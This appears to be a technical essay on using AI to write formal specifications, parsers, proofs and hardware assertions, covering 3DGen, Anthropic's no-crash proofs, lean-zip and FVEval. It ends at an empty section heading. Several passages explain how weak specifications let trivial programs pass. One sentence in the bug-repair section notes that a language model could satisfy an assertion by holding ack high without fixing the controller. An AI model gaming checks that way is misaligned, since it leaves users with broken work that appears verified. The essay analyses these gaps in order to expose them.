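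PDD Kit tries to prevent vibe verification by starting from intent that people have approved. This helps, but in its diagram the approval comes before the formal specification. Two reviewers could agree on "only admin accounts get admin tokens" and never see that the contract requires `account.is_admin` as a precondition. The model that reviews the result for gaps might notice, or it might make the same mistake as the model that wrote the contract. Farchi caught the missing ownership rule by reviewing the contract itself.

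In the discussion of *From Intent to Proof*, the supporter of Midspiral's approach suggests "intent debugging" tools, which would show people who don't read logic what a contract allows. For the token rule, such a tool could show the team that the contract permits a site where no admin ever gets an admin token, so that they can decide whether that is acceptable. Midspiral's claimcheck also looks for mismatches between requirements and their formal versions.

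Another option is a notation that covers less but stays close to what users see. *FlowCheck* (Wu, 2026) lets people state through an application's interface where information should go, such as from a form to a later page. A code-analysis tool then checks the program. It found all 30 faults that Wu had planted in four applications written by Claude Code, with no false alarms, though planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. A contract suits the login rule better than FlowCheck does, because a token's admin rights don't appear on the screen.

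For code as sensitive as a login, at least one of PDD Kit's two reviewers should therefore be able to read the `requires` and `ensures` clauses and the list of trusted functions. In the token example, the reviewer would read three short conditions and the assumptions about the password library and the database.

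## A format language that compiles to parsers: 3DGen

With Verus, every program an agent writes needs a new proof. Developers of a domain-specific language can instead write one compiler for all the tasks the language covers and prove the compiler correct once.

3D, short for Dependent Data Descriptions, is a language for describing the layout of binary messages, such as network packets, and can express little else. The EverParse compiler turns a 3D description into a *parser*, which here means C code that checks whether incoming bytes form a valid message. Both grew out of Project Everest, a Microsoft Research effort to build verified software for secure communication.

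Parsers are worth this effort because attackers can choose their input. For example, the Linux code that reads the headers of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, lacked a bounds check for about 20 years, until a patch in 2019 (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022, *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*).

### A format with two fields

Suppose a message consists of a length byte followed by that many bytes of text, with a limit of four. A 3D description could be:

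```c
entrypoint typedef struct _Message {
  UINT8 Length { Length <= 4 };
  UINT8 Body[:byte-size Length];
} Message;
```

`UINT8` is a single byte. The condition in braces makes the first field a refinement type, and the size of the second field depends on the value of the first. `entrypoint` makes the generated check available to other programs. The table shows what the parser does with some inputs, written in hexadecimal, where `61`, `62` and `63` stand for the letters a, b and c:

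| Input | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `03 61 62 63` | Accept | Three bytes follow, as the length requires |
| `00` | Accept | An empty body is allowed |
| Nothing | Reject | There is no length byte |
| `03 61 62` | Reject | The length is 3, but only two bytes follow |
| `05 61 62 63 64 65` | Reject | The length is over the limit |
| `02 61 62 63` | Accept | The input starts with a valid message |

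A handwritten parser that doesn't check the length byte in `03 61 62` against the size of the message might read past the end of the message into adjacent memory.

The last row may surprise people. According to Project Everest's language reference, the generated check looks for a valid message at the start of the input, so it ignores any bytes left over. To forbid extra bytes, whoever writes the description can add the packet's total size as a parameter and require `Length` to be one less than that size.

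### What EverParse proves

Project Everest's manual, *3d*, lists the guarantees. The parser accepts every message that fits the description and rejects all others. It never reads outside the input, its arithmetic never overflows, and it reads each byte at most once. The last guarantee matters when an attacker can change a message during the check, as a virtual machine can if it shares memory with its host. A parser that read a byte twice could approve a length of 3, then read 200 after the attacker had changed it.

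EverParse also checks the arithmetic in the description itself. It rejects the condition `left + right <= 42` for two 32-bit numbers, because the sum can overflow and wrap around to a small number that passes the check. The description has to use `left <= 42 && right <= 42 - left` instead.

The user writes no proofs. EverParse interprets each description both as a mathematical function that defines the valid messages and as a program that checks messages field by field. Swamy and colleagues proved in F\* that the two agree for every description that passes 3D's type checker. EverParse then specialises its general checking program to one description and converts the result to C. People still have to trust F\*, the SMT solver, the software that reads 3D, the converter and the C compiler.

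Microsoft uses the generated parsers in Windows to check network traffic between virtual machines and their host. EverParse took 82 seconds to generate and verify more than 23,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of 3D. The parsers met a requirement to add less than 2% to the processing time per byte. Several of Microsoft's fuzzers, which look for bugs by sending random input, became much less useful because the parsers rejected nearly everything they sent.

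Most of the remaining human work went into the descriptions. Some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years, so the team had to work out the rules.

### From a standards document to a description

3DGen uses AI agents to draft the descriptions. Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, started from RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols in prose and diagrams. Three agents, all running on a version of GPT-4, divided the work:

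1. A domain expert agent reads the RFC and explains the format.
2. A developer agent, which has the 3D manual, writes a description.
3. A planner agent runs the 3D checker and reports any errors in syntax or types.
4. Once the description compiles, the planner runs the parser on sample packets and reports any that it wrongly accepts or rejects.

The agents repeat the last three steps until the description passes or they reach a limit. For VXLAN, a protocol for virtual networks, the RFC's prose describes a one-bit flag first and then the reserved bits around it, and only a diagram shows their real order in the packet. The agents first put the fields in the wrong order, then corrected the order after a sample packet failed.

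3DTestGen produces many of the sample packets. It translates a description into formulas and uses an SMT solver to find bytes that the description accepts or rejects. It can also look for a packet that one candidate description accepts and another rejects. TiCoder also chooses questions that distinguish between candidates, but it can only compare programs on tests that a model has generated, whereas the solver searches all possible packets.

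Suppose a standard defines the first byte of a message as "the length" without specifying what it measures. In one candidate description, the length covers only the body, and in another, it covers the whole message, including the length byte. The solver could return `00`, which only the first description accepts, and `03 61 62`, which only the second accepts. Someone who knows the protocol can then say which packet is valid. If the solver proves that no packet distinguishes the two descriptions, they accept exactly the same messages.

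### Results on 20 protocols

Fakhoury and colleagues tested 3DGen on 20 formats, including TCP, UDP, IPv4 and IPv6. (Lahiri's article gives DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC as examples, but none is in the paper's list.) The agents made five attempts at each format, each with up to 15 rounds of corrections. The tests for each format were a few real packets and about 200 generated ones. The correct answers came from Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic.

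At first, 3DGen produced a passing description for only 9 of the 20 formats, and 23 of the 100 attempts passed. The researchers examined the 11 failures and concluded that the descriptions followed the RFCs but Wireshark did not. Wireshark is a diagnostic tool, so it accepts many faulty packets. For example, the RFC for TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol, defines five operation codes, but Wireshark also accepted others. With IPv6, Wireshark was stricter than the description because it also checked the message inside the packet.

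Two of the researchers then checked the disputed answers against the RFCs and corrected them by hand. After that, at least one description passed for each of the 20 formats, so the headline result of 20 out of 20 depends on these corrections. Most of them look justified, but some required judgement. For example, the RFC for RTP, which carries audio and video, says that it defines version 2 but doesn't quite say that a parser must reject other versions.

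This process could correct Wireshark only where it disagreed with a generated description. If both missed the same rule, the tests passed. The researchers could look for such cases in seven formats, because EverParse's developers had already described them by hand:

| Format | Comparison with the experts' description |
|---|---|
| IPv6, Ethernet | Equivalent |
| UDP, ICMP, VXLAN | The experts had made a mistake, and the two were equivalent once it was fixed |
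| TCP, IPv4 | 3DGen's description passed every test but lacked some rules |

The experts' three mistakes are good evidence that 3DGen can help even people who know the language well. But two of the seven generated descriptions were too permissive, and the other 13 formats had no expert description that might have exposed similar gaps. 3DGen found the missing rules when the researchers generated new tests from the experts' IPv4 description, but someone describing a new format wouldn't have an expert description to use.

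Comparing candidate descriptions can expose some gaps without an expert. For seven of the eight formats with more than one passing description, at least two descriptions accepted different packets. One description of ARP, which matches network addresses to devices, allowed extra data at the end that the RFC doesn't mention. The stricter description was right for both ARP and IPv4, so Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that users could prefer stricter descriptions. But if the agents had invented a restriction, following that rule would produce a parser that rejects valid packets.

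People also had to cut long RFCs down to the relevant pages, collect real packets, and add dummy contents to some test packets so that Wireshark wouldn't reject them for trivial reasons. The descriptions left to review were short, averaging 26 lines. The longest, for ICMP, had 99 lines and produced 1,208 lines of C. The researchers left user studies for later, so the results don't show whether people new to 3D can spot a missing rule in a description.

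### Later work

EverParse now includes the test generator, so anyone who writes 3D can generate sample packets or compare two versions of a description. The developers are also working on replacing old parsers. *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, a 2025 talk at the LangSec Workshop, presented a method that derives descriptions from existing code as well as documents. Ramananandro's *EverParse* slides from the same year call this project AutoParse. AI agents first move the parsing code into a separate function, then infer a description that matches its behaviour on tests, and finally replace the old code with the verified parser. Treating the old code's results as the correct answers saves labelling, but it can carry the code's mistakes into the new description. Fakhoury and colleagues had already warned against blindly matching an older tool.

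In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) use 3D for access rules like the admin rule in PDD Kit, making permission part of the format that the parser checks. Their software packs a web request, the user's role and permissions, and up to eight rules into 75 bytes. The parser accepts these bytes only if a rule allows the request and the user hasn't sent too many requests. In their example, one rule lets administrators read and change a policy page, and another lets operators read it. If an operator tries to change the page, the parser rejects the request because the first rule doesn't match the operator's role and the second doesn't match the action.

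The description has 245 lines and produces about 4,000 lines of C. Because the proof covers every set of rules that fits the layout, an administrator can edit the rules for existing pages without a new proof. The tradeoff is that the rules can't use wildcards, such as a single rule that covers every page whose address starts with `/admin`. The parser will also enforce an unwise rule, such as one that lets operators change the policy page.

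### A correct parser for the wrong format

Even a description complete enough to generate code from can differ from what the user meant. The experts made mistakes in their descriptions of UDP, ICMP and VXLAN, and EverParse would have generated parsers proved to match those descriptions rather than the actual formats.

Some mistakes can escape the comparison tool as well. TCP sends the more significant byte of a two-byte number first, but 3D's `UINT16` type reads the less significant byte first. If a description used `UINT16` instead of the correct `UINT16BE`, an application would read a maximum segment size of 1,460, sent as `05 B4`, as 46,085. If the description puts no limit on the number, both types accept any two bytes, so the solver would find the two descriptions equivalent. It compares which messages they accept, not the values the application receives.

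Better models may misread fewer standards, but *RFCLLM* (2026) warns that research often assumes language models understand RFCs perfectly, which may not be true. Ramananandro likewise states in slides that people still have to review the descriptions, and adds that they may trust a description less than if they had written it themselves. Ramananandro urges people who write internet standards to include a formal description in each RFC. That would remove the translation step, and the people who know what the format should be would approve the description.

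Extending the approach also takes a lot of work. 3D has no recursion, so it can't describe formats that allow lists nested to any depth, such as CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) covers CBOR with new libraries and proofs and a separate compiler for CDDL, a language for describing CBOR data. Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* still labels this compiler experimental. The compiler can generate Rust as well as C, whereas the 3D manual documents only C.

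That investment makes sense for formats that millions of machines share, but it is harder to justify for one company's refund rules, which may change every few months. Such rules also have no equivalent of Wireshark, so people at the company would have to judge every sample case themselves.

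## Existing test programs turned into proofs: Anthropic and Theorem

A property is called *generic* if it makes sense for almost any program, such as not crashing, unlike refund rules, which each company has to define for itself. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced that Claude had proved a generic safety property for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work as turning tests into proofs. The libraries already had small test programs, which supplied most of the specification.

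### From a fuzzing harness to a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzzer needs a *harness*, a short program that passes each input to the library. Here is an illustrative harness for a parser that reads a length byte followed by up to four bytes of text:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  parse_message(data, size);
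  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different data and records any crash. Early fuzzers chose the data blindly. Charlie (2026), in *Binary Coverage the Wrong Way*, recalls that these fuzzers could run for a week without getting past a check for a particular packet header. A random guess matches a four-byte header once in about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts, which takes five days on average at 10,000 attempts a second. Newer fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and modify those, which works much better, but they still try only a sample of the possible inputs.

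The theorem replaces the sample with a statement about all inputs up to a certain size:

*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally.*

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could run them all. A proof covers them all by treating the input's bytes as unknown. Suppose the message parser copies the text into a four-byte buffer. Before the copy, the proof must show that the length is at most 4 and that the input contains at least that many more bytes. If the code has just checked both conditions, they hold for every input that reaches the copy. If the first check is missing, the proof fails at the copy instruction, and an input such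 as `05 61 62 63 64 65` triggers the bug.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. Nobody had to read the proofs because, as Kleppmann argues, a model's invented steps do no harm if the checker rejects them and the model has to try again.

The harness doesn't check the value that `parse_message` returns, so the theorem doesn't constrain it. A parser that accepted or rejected every message would satisfy the theorem. If a harness contains assertions about results, Claude has to prove those too, but someone has to write them first.

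### The machine in the theorem

The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. A proof about C source code would also depend on the compiler being correct, and compilers have bugs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives another reason to work on compiled code. Each programming language needs its own mathematical model, but programs in all of them can compile to the same machine instructions.

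Somebody still has to model the machine. The theorem assumes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of how Linux responds to it. The program is *statically linked*, meaning that it contains a copy of all the library code it uses. Each assumption leaves room for bugs that the theorem doesn't exclude:

| What the theorem covers | A bug it could miss |
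|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | A 32-bit size counter that overflows at 4 GB |
| One thread | Two threads that change the same list at once |
| A fixed amount of memory | Code that mishandles a failed memory request on a smaller device |
| A RISC-V program | A mistake in code written specially for another processor |
| The calls in the harness | A fault in a function that the harness never calls |

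The choice of processor matters in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs used musl, a simpler one. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that musl on RISC-V uses 14 instructions, including 4 jumps, to compare two pieces of text. The glibc version selected for the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

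Zellic and V12, two security groups, started their x86 project in mid-September 2026 and published a first result six weeks later. It covers every run of a glibc program from start to finish, but it assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up. Extending Anthropic's theorems to the computers most people use therefore looks possible but takes considerable work.

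Keles adds that the models of the processor and of Linux are large and also need checking. If the Linux model is wrong about what happens when a program requests more memory, Rocq can accept a proof that doesn't apply to the real system.

### Scale, effort and bugs

Claude proved the property for 239 harnesses in the 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, although Keles puts it at a billion lines. Even the lower figure averages about 750,000 lines per harness. Anthropic reported that the work took a few weeks. Its post has fifteen authors, and if they had all worked on it full time for six weeks, the human effort would have been under two person-years. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the computing and the years other people spent building Rocq.

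The proofs also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude patched some libraries before proving the property, so those theorems apply only to the patched code. Anthropic's release includes proofs for programs that needed no changes. It also includes specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't prove, so the 239 harnesses are only the successful attempts.

Theorem reported a bug in the compression library zlib. According to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, the function `inflateGetDictionary` could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. A zlib file starts with a header that gives a *window size*, the amount of earlier data the decompressor must remember. The format allows at most 32 KB, but the header has room for values up to 8 MB. To trigger the bug, a program had to read a header with an invalid size, then call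 one of two functions that reset the decompressor or skip damaged data. The bug was present from version 1.2.8, released in 2013, to version 1.3.2.

The bugs that a no-crash theorem rules out depend on which functions the harness calls. If a harness only decompressed data and never called `inflateGetDictionary`, its theorem could be true with the bug still in the library.

Bug reports are perhaps the easiest part of the project to trust. Keles points out that a person can read and confirm a bug report, whereas confirming that software is "verified" means examining definitions and machine models. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise another Anthropic code library and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to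 find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

### The comparison with seL4

For years, the standard example of how much work verification takes was seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. By comparison, 123 libraries in a few weeks looks like an enormous improvement.

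Much of the improvement is real, but the two projects proved very different things. The seL4 specification describes how the kernel must respond to each request from a program, such as which program receives a message and who may use a piece of memory. The proof shows that the C code does this, and freedom from crashes is only one consequence. The proof would fail for a kernel that refused every request, even if it never crashed. Anthropic's no-crash theorem would still hold if a library's code were replaced in the same way.

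Anthropic's theorems go further than the original seL4 proof in one respect, because Claude's proofs cover the compiled program. The seL4 proof went only as far as the C code and assumed the compiler was correct. This difference helps explain why an average harness needed nearly four times as many lines of proof as all of seL4, for a much weaker property, since a single line of C can become several machine instructions. There is also little reason to keep a model's proofs short if nobody will read them.

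Another kernel would be a fairer comparison. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post. Proofs about a library can assume that Linux manages memory and devices correctly, but a kernel has to do these jobs itself, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to model details such as interrupts, memory address translation and power failures.

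### lean-zip and the round trip

Some generic properties do cover a program's results. One is the *round-trip* property, which says that decompressing compressed data restores the original. Claude proved this for lean-zip, its Lean translation of zlib. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the theorem, which covers every compression level and takes only a few lines to state, although the program is large. Similar theorems make sense for encryption and many other pairs of functions that undo each other.

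One way to find out what a specification leaves out is to write the laziest program that satisfies it. For the round trip, that program returns its input unchanged, as in this example with a simplified version of the theorem:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
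    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Here `.ok` marks a successful result, and the whole proof is `rfl`, which tells Lean that the two sides are equal by definition.

The obvious repair is to require that the compressed data always be shorter than the original, but no program can satisfy that together with the round trip. There are 2ⁿ different files of *n* bits, but only

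1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

shorter ones. At least two files would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor couldn't return both. A workable requirement has to be narrower. For example, a million identical bytes should shrink to fewer than 10,000. Even that needs an exception, because level 0 in zlib deliberately stores data without compressing it. Deciding how much compression is enough, and for which files, depends on what the files are for.

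The theorem also does not specify the file format. A pair of functions could satisfy it while using a private format that no other program can read. De Moura reports that lean-zip passed the existing test suite in addition to being proved, and tests are a sensible way to check for both problems.

A more serious omission is that the theorem covers only data that `compress` has just produced, while an attacker can send the decompressor any bytes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a fuzzer. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that the fuzzer found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. According to the explanation quoted by jmason.ie (2026), one bug came from a missing specification and allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unavailable.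 The other let a program write outside its memory and was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

Two bugs in so many runs is a good result, and the fuzzer found no memory errors in the C code that Lean had generated. But the first bug is the kind of fault that a harness for the decompressor might have covered, since a harness passes in arbitrary bytes. The two generic properties complement each other:

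| Fault in a compression library | No-crash theorem for the decompressor | Round-trip theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on a damaged file | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Loses the last byte of some files | Allows it | Rules it out |
| Never makes a file smaller | Allows it | Allows it |
| Uses a format no other program can read | Allows it | Allows it |

### The price of saying more

Generic properties take people little effort to specify because one short statement works for hundreds of libraries. It applies so widely because it leaves out what is specific to each library. Suppose someone asks an agent for a backup tool that keeps each version of a file for 30 days. The tool could use a compressor that satisfies both theorems and still delete yesterday's version instead of last month's. No existing harness covers the 30-day rule, so the user has to state it.

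For this reason, Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. "zlib is verified" could mean that it doesn't crash in one harness or that it does everything described in its documentation.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the unmodified code of the messaging app Signal, compiled for ARM processors, has several specific security properties. One is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

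Those 26,000 lines are a tiny fraction of the total. Other projects can reuse the processor model more easily than the specifications of Signal's security. In AlphaProof Code, an agent writes these specifications under human guidance, and the provers use only an approved version. Someone who understands how Signal should protect its users has to read that version carefully, which takes far more work than agreeing that a library shouldn't crash.

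## Assertions that state design intent for chips

Chip designers routinely write the project-specific properties that most software teams leave out, because mistakes in chips cost more. A company can patch a faulty program after release, but it can't rewire a chip it has already manufactured. Unless software can work around the fault, the company has to correct the design and make the chip again, which engineers call a *re-spin*. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. It also cites a 2024 industry study in which verification teams peaked at over 14 engineers on average, compared with about 12 designers. The designers also spent half their time on verification.

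Much of this work concerns *register-transfer-level* (RTL) code, which describes a circuit as registers that hold values and logic that computes their next values at each tick of a clock. Engineers write RTL code in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog, and tools turn it into a physical layout. SystemVerilog includes a notation for requirements called *SystemVerilog Assertions* (SVA). About 80% of projects that verify with assertions use SVA.

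Engineers can check an assertion in simulation, which runs the circuit on chosen inputs, or with a *model checker*. A model checker treats the circuit as a set of states and searches for a reachable state that breaks the assertion. If it finds one, it returns a cycle-by-cycle trace of the inputs that lead there. If it proves that none exists, the assertion holds for every possible sequence of inputs. But each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so on a large design the checker may run out of time without an answer.

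### Every request is acknowledged within three cycles

Suppose a processor sends requests to a memory controller, and the team wants every request acknowledged within three clock cycles. In SVA, the rule could be:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  req |-> ##[1:3] ack);
```

- **`@(posedge clk)`** samples the signals once per cycle, when the clock signal rises.
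- **`disable iff (reset)`** abandons the check if the circuit resets.
- **`req |->`** starts a check in every cycle in which `req` is high.
- **`##[1:3] ack`** requires `ack` to be high one, two or three cycles later.

The similar operator `|=>` starts counting one cycle later, so `req |=> ##[1:3] ack` moves the window to cycles 2 to 4. For a single request in cycle 0, the two versions give these results:

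| Cycle of the only acknowledgement | Window of cycles 1 to 3 | Window of cycles 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail |
| 2 or 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | Pass |
| Never | Fail | Fail |

Changing `|->` to `|=>` in `req |-> ##[1:3] ack` delays the window by one cycle, so the assertion rejects a correct controller that acknowledges after one cycle and accepts a faulty one that takes four. Someone who prefers `|=>` can write `req |=> ##[0:2] ack`, which restores the original window.

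If `req` never rises, the assertion passes without testing anything, much like a vacuous contract in software. This can happen if the simulation never sends a request or someone connected `req` to the wrong wire. Engineers can guard against it by adding `cover property (@(posedge clk) req);`, which makes the tool look for a run that contains a request.

Even with plenty of requests, a controller that permanently holds `ack` high satisfies the assertion. A controller that answers requests in cycles 0, 1 and 2 with a single acknowledgement in cycle 3 also satisfies it, because cycle 3 falls within all three windows. The English sentence leaves unclear whether each request needs its own acknowledgement and whether an acknowledgement in the same cycle as the request counts. If it does count, the window should be `##[0:3]`.

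### How FVEval scores an assertion

Researchers from UC Berkeley and the chip company NVIDIA built an early broad test of whether models can write such assertions. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, set three tasks:

| Task | Cases | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 79 | An expert's description and the surrounding test code | Equivalence to the expert's assertion |
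| Machine-made | 300 | A description of a randomly generated assertion | Equivalence to that assertion |
| Design only | 192 | RTL code without a written requirement | A tool can prove the assertion |

To test equivalence, the commercial tool Jasper tries to prove that no sequence of signals satisfies one assertion and breaks the other. A model earns partial credit if one assertion implies the other. Here is how that scoring would treat three wrong windows for the handshake:

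| Model's window | Compared with `##[1:3]` | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| `##[1:2]` | Stricter | Partial |
| `##[1:4]` | Looser | Partial |
| `##[2:4]` | Stricter about cycle 1, looser about cycle 4 | None |

GPT-4o did best on the expert-written task. Its assertions had valid syntax in 91.1% of cases, but only 45.6% were equivalent to the expert's, or 58.2% with partial credit. On the machine-made task, it matched 43.0% of the assertions without examples in the prompt and 46.7% with three.

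An assertion that can never fail can still earn partial credit. One description required a queue to eventually release data after a write. The expert wrote `wr_push |-> strong(##[0:$] rd_pop)`, where `$` means there is no upper limit on the wait. GPT-4o wrote `wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`, which starts the window one cycle late, but the missing `strong` matters more. Without it, the assertion fails only when a release has become impossible, and a release could always come later, so the assertion holds even for a queue that never releases anything. It earned partial credit because the expert's assertion implies it, as any assertion implies a statement that is always true.

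Kang and colleagues attribute the gap between full and partial credit to ambiguous English, and some cases support this explanation. One English description stated that an arbiter, which shares a resource between devices, is never in three conditions "at the same time". The expert's assertion ruled out any two of the conditions occurring together, while GPT-4o's ruled out only all three occurring together.

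The design-only task rewards weak assertions even more directly. For *state machines*, circuits that move between a few named states, GPT-4o wrote a provable assertion 37.3% of the time on the first attempt and 90.0% within five attempts. In one successful attempt, it asserted that a circuit in state 2 would go next to state 0, 1 or 3. The circuit has only four states, so this only rules out staying in state 2. The real circuit chooses among the other three states according to its inputs, but a broken one that always went to state 0 would also pass.

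### From a sentence to a whole specification

The first two FVEval tasks give the model a single requirement. On a real project, engineers have to find the requirements in documents that mix prose, tables and timing diagrams, then match them to signals in the circuit. A document might mention an "acknowledgement" that the RTL calls `mem_ack_n`, which goes low to signal an acknowledgement. An assertion that waits for `mem_ack_n` to go high would check the opposite of the requirement.

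AssertLLM, an early system that works from whole documents, divides the job into extracting the requirements, matching them to signals and writing the assertions. Later systems add more steps. AssertCoder, for example, converts diagrams and waveforms into structured text before a model writes any assertions. Zheng and colleagues point out that each conversion adds a chance of losing or distorting a requirement.

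Training on hardware code also helps. The VERT dataset has 20,000 pairs of RTL snippets and assertions, and smaller open models trained on it outperformed GPT-4o on the tasks in VERT's own evaluation. A chip company could run such a model on its own computers to keep its designs secret. But the snippets average only 18 lines, so the result shows little about whether models can find the important requirements in a long document.

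*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of 83 complete designs, such as processors, encryption circuits and memory controllers. It is more realistic than many earlier benchmarks, which gave the model the correct RTL. Engineers write assertions to find out whether their RTL is correct, so they have no known-correct version to work from. *AssertLLM2* uses the correct RTL only for scoring. In its *bug-prevention* setting, a model receives only the specification, as it would before any RTL exists. In the *bug-hunting* setting, it also receives RTL with five planted bugs.

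The benchmark is still easier than real work in one respect, because preparing it made poor specifications more complete. At a company, engineers would have to supply the missing details themselves. For the benchmark, a model first reorganised each specification under standard headings, and experts checked the result against the original. This cut the documents for SD-card controllers from 73,377 tokens to 5,530, but the text for a clock-synchronisation circuit grew from 618 tokens to 3,139. Part of that growth may come from turning figures into words.

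### Coverage and planted bugs

A hundred proved assertions can leave most of a chip unchecked, so researchers also measure how much of the chip the whole set covers. One measure is the *cone of influence*, all the logic that can affect the signals in an assertion. Another is *proof coverage*, the logic needed to prove the assertion. The assertion `ack || !ack` is always true, so its proof needs none of the logic in its large cone of influence. A large gap between the two measures can therefore reveal trivial assertions. High proof coverage doesn't show that an assertion is right, because an assertion with the wrong time limit can involve as much of the circuit as one with the correct limit.

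*Mutation testing* plants bugs in a correct design and counts how many of them make an assertion fail. The handshake assertion would catch some bugs in the memory controller and miss others:

| Planted bug | Does the assertion fail? |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement takes four cycles | Yes |
| The controller never acknowledges | Yes |
| `ack` is always high | No |
| The controller returns the wrong data | No |

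For each design, AssertLLM2 includes 20 versions with one planted bug each, or 1,660 versions in total. *AssertGen* (2025) reports one of the clearer improvements on this kind of test. Its method extracts goals from the specification and links them to chains of signals in the RTL. On a controller for I²C, a common way to connect chips, its assertions caught 31.14% of the planted bugs, while those of two earlier systems, AssertLLM and Spec2Assertion, caught under 2%. The comparison favours AssertGen somewhat, because the earlier systems work from the specification alone and can't refer to internal signals that it doesn't mention.

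AssertGen still missed more than two-thirds of the bugs. Its developers respond that assertions usually protect selected properties and needn't catch most faults. That defence is fair for a few assertions that an engineer chose to guard against a particular danger, but not for a generated set that a team relies on as its main check. The time needed for measurement is another obstacle. The developers left their largest design out of the mutation test because it would have taken more than 120 hours.

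No single figure shows which system is best. According to Zheng and colleagues, SANGAM was tested on two designs, AssertCoder on three and ChatSVA on 24, with different measures of success. A system could easily have a high proof rate on two small designs and still detect few of the bugs in a large one.

### Assertions that repeat the design's bugs

Giving a model the RTL helps it find the right signals, but can also lead it to copy the design's mistakes. Suppose the specification limits the controller to three cycles, but an engineer sets the limit to four. A model that reads the RTL may write `req |-> ##[1:4] ack`, which the model checker will prove. An assertion based on the specification would require `##[1:3]` and fail, exposing the bug. Daikon had the same weakness when it inferred conditions from faulty programs. Zheng and colleagues recommend using the RTL to settle implementation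 details without letting it override the specification.

Models can also misread correct RTL. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) describes a trap in code with several branches. Here is an illustrative case, from logic that decides which device may use a shared memory:

```systemverilog
if (cpu_req)       owner = CPU;
else if (disk_req) owner = DISK;
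```

The processor has priority, so the disk gets access to the memory only when the disk requests it and the processor doesn't. If a model leaves out the condition on the processor and asserts that the disk has access whenever `disk_req` is high, the assertion fails on a correct circuit when both request the memory.

Checking assertions on a different implementation with the same behaviour can detect those that depend too heavily on the code's structure. *EquivSVA* (2026) provides a dataset for this purpose. But the check can't reveal a bug that every implementation shares, and the four-cycle limit would remain in any rewrite that preserved the controller's behaviour.

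*SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) instead compares the assertions with the written specification. The system checks whether the specification supports each English property and then each assertion, and sends mismatches back for correction. It does not need correct RTL, so it is practical for new designs. But it has to interpret the text, so an ambiguous phrase such as "within three cycles" remains a problem.

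The quality of the assertions matters even more if agents use them to repair designs. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, Das, Jha and colleagues give a language model the failing assertions and accept a repair only if it passes a model checker. On a RISC-V processor with planted bugs, the method repaired up to 98% of single-line bugs and 93% of multi-line ones. But if the handshake assertion were the only one, a language model could satisfy it by holding `ack` high without fixing a slow memory controller.

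### Where the architect had to clarify

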